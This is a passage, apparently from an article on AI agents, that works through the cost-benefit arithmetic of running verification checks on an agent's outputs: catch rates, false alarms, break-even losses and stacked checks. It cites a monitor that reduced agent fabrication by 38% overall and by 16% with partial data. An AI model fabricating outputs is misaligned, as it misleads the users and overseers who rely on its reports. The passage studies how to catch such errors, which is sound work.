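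If a mistake would cost $200, the check saves 0.05 × 0.60 × $200 = $6.00 on average, so it is worth running. If a mistake would cost $20, the check saves only $0.60, and the agent would do better to accept the occasional error. The check breaks even when a mistake would cost about $48.

False alarms make up nearly two thirds of the cost in this example. If the check never rejected a correct output, it would be worth running for any loss above about $17. A developer may therefore gain more from reducing false alarms than from making the check cheaper to run.

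The catch rate depends on the kind of error. The Monitor reduced fabrication by 38% across all faults, but by only 16% with partial data. At a catch rate of 16%, the check on the $200 decision would save $1.60, barely more than it costs. The formula also treats the whole loss as avoided once the check catches an error, which is true only if the agent has a good fallback, such as another source or a person to ask.

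The same calculation shows how many checks to run. After the first check on the $200 decision, about 2% of outputs are still wrong. A second check with the same costs and catch rate would save about $2.40, so it is worthwhile. A third would save about $1 but cost $1.45. This assumes that each check has a 60% chance of catching the errors that remain, which isn't true if two checks miss the same kinds of errors. For example, recomputing the $32,000 total a second time would catch nothing.
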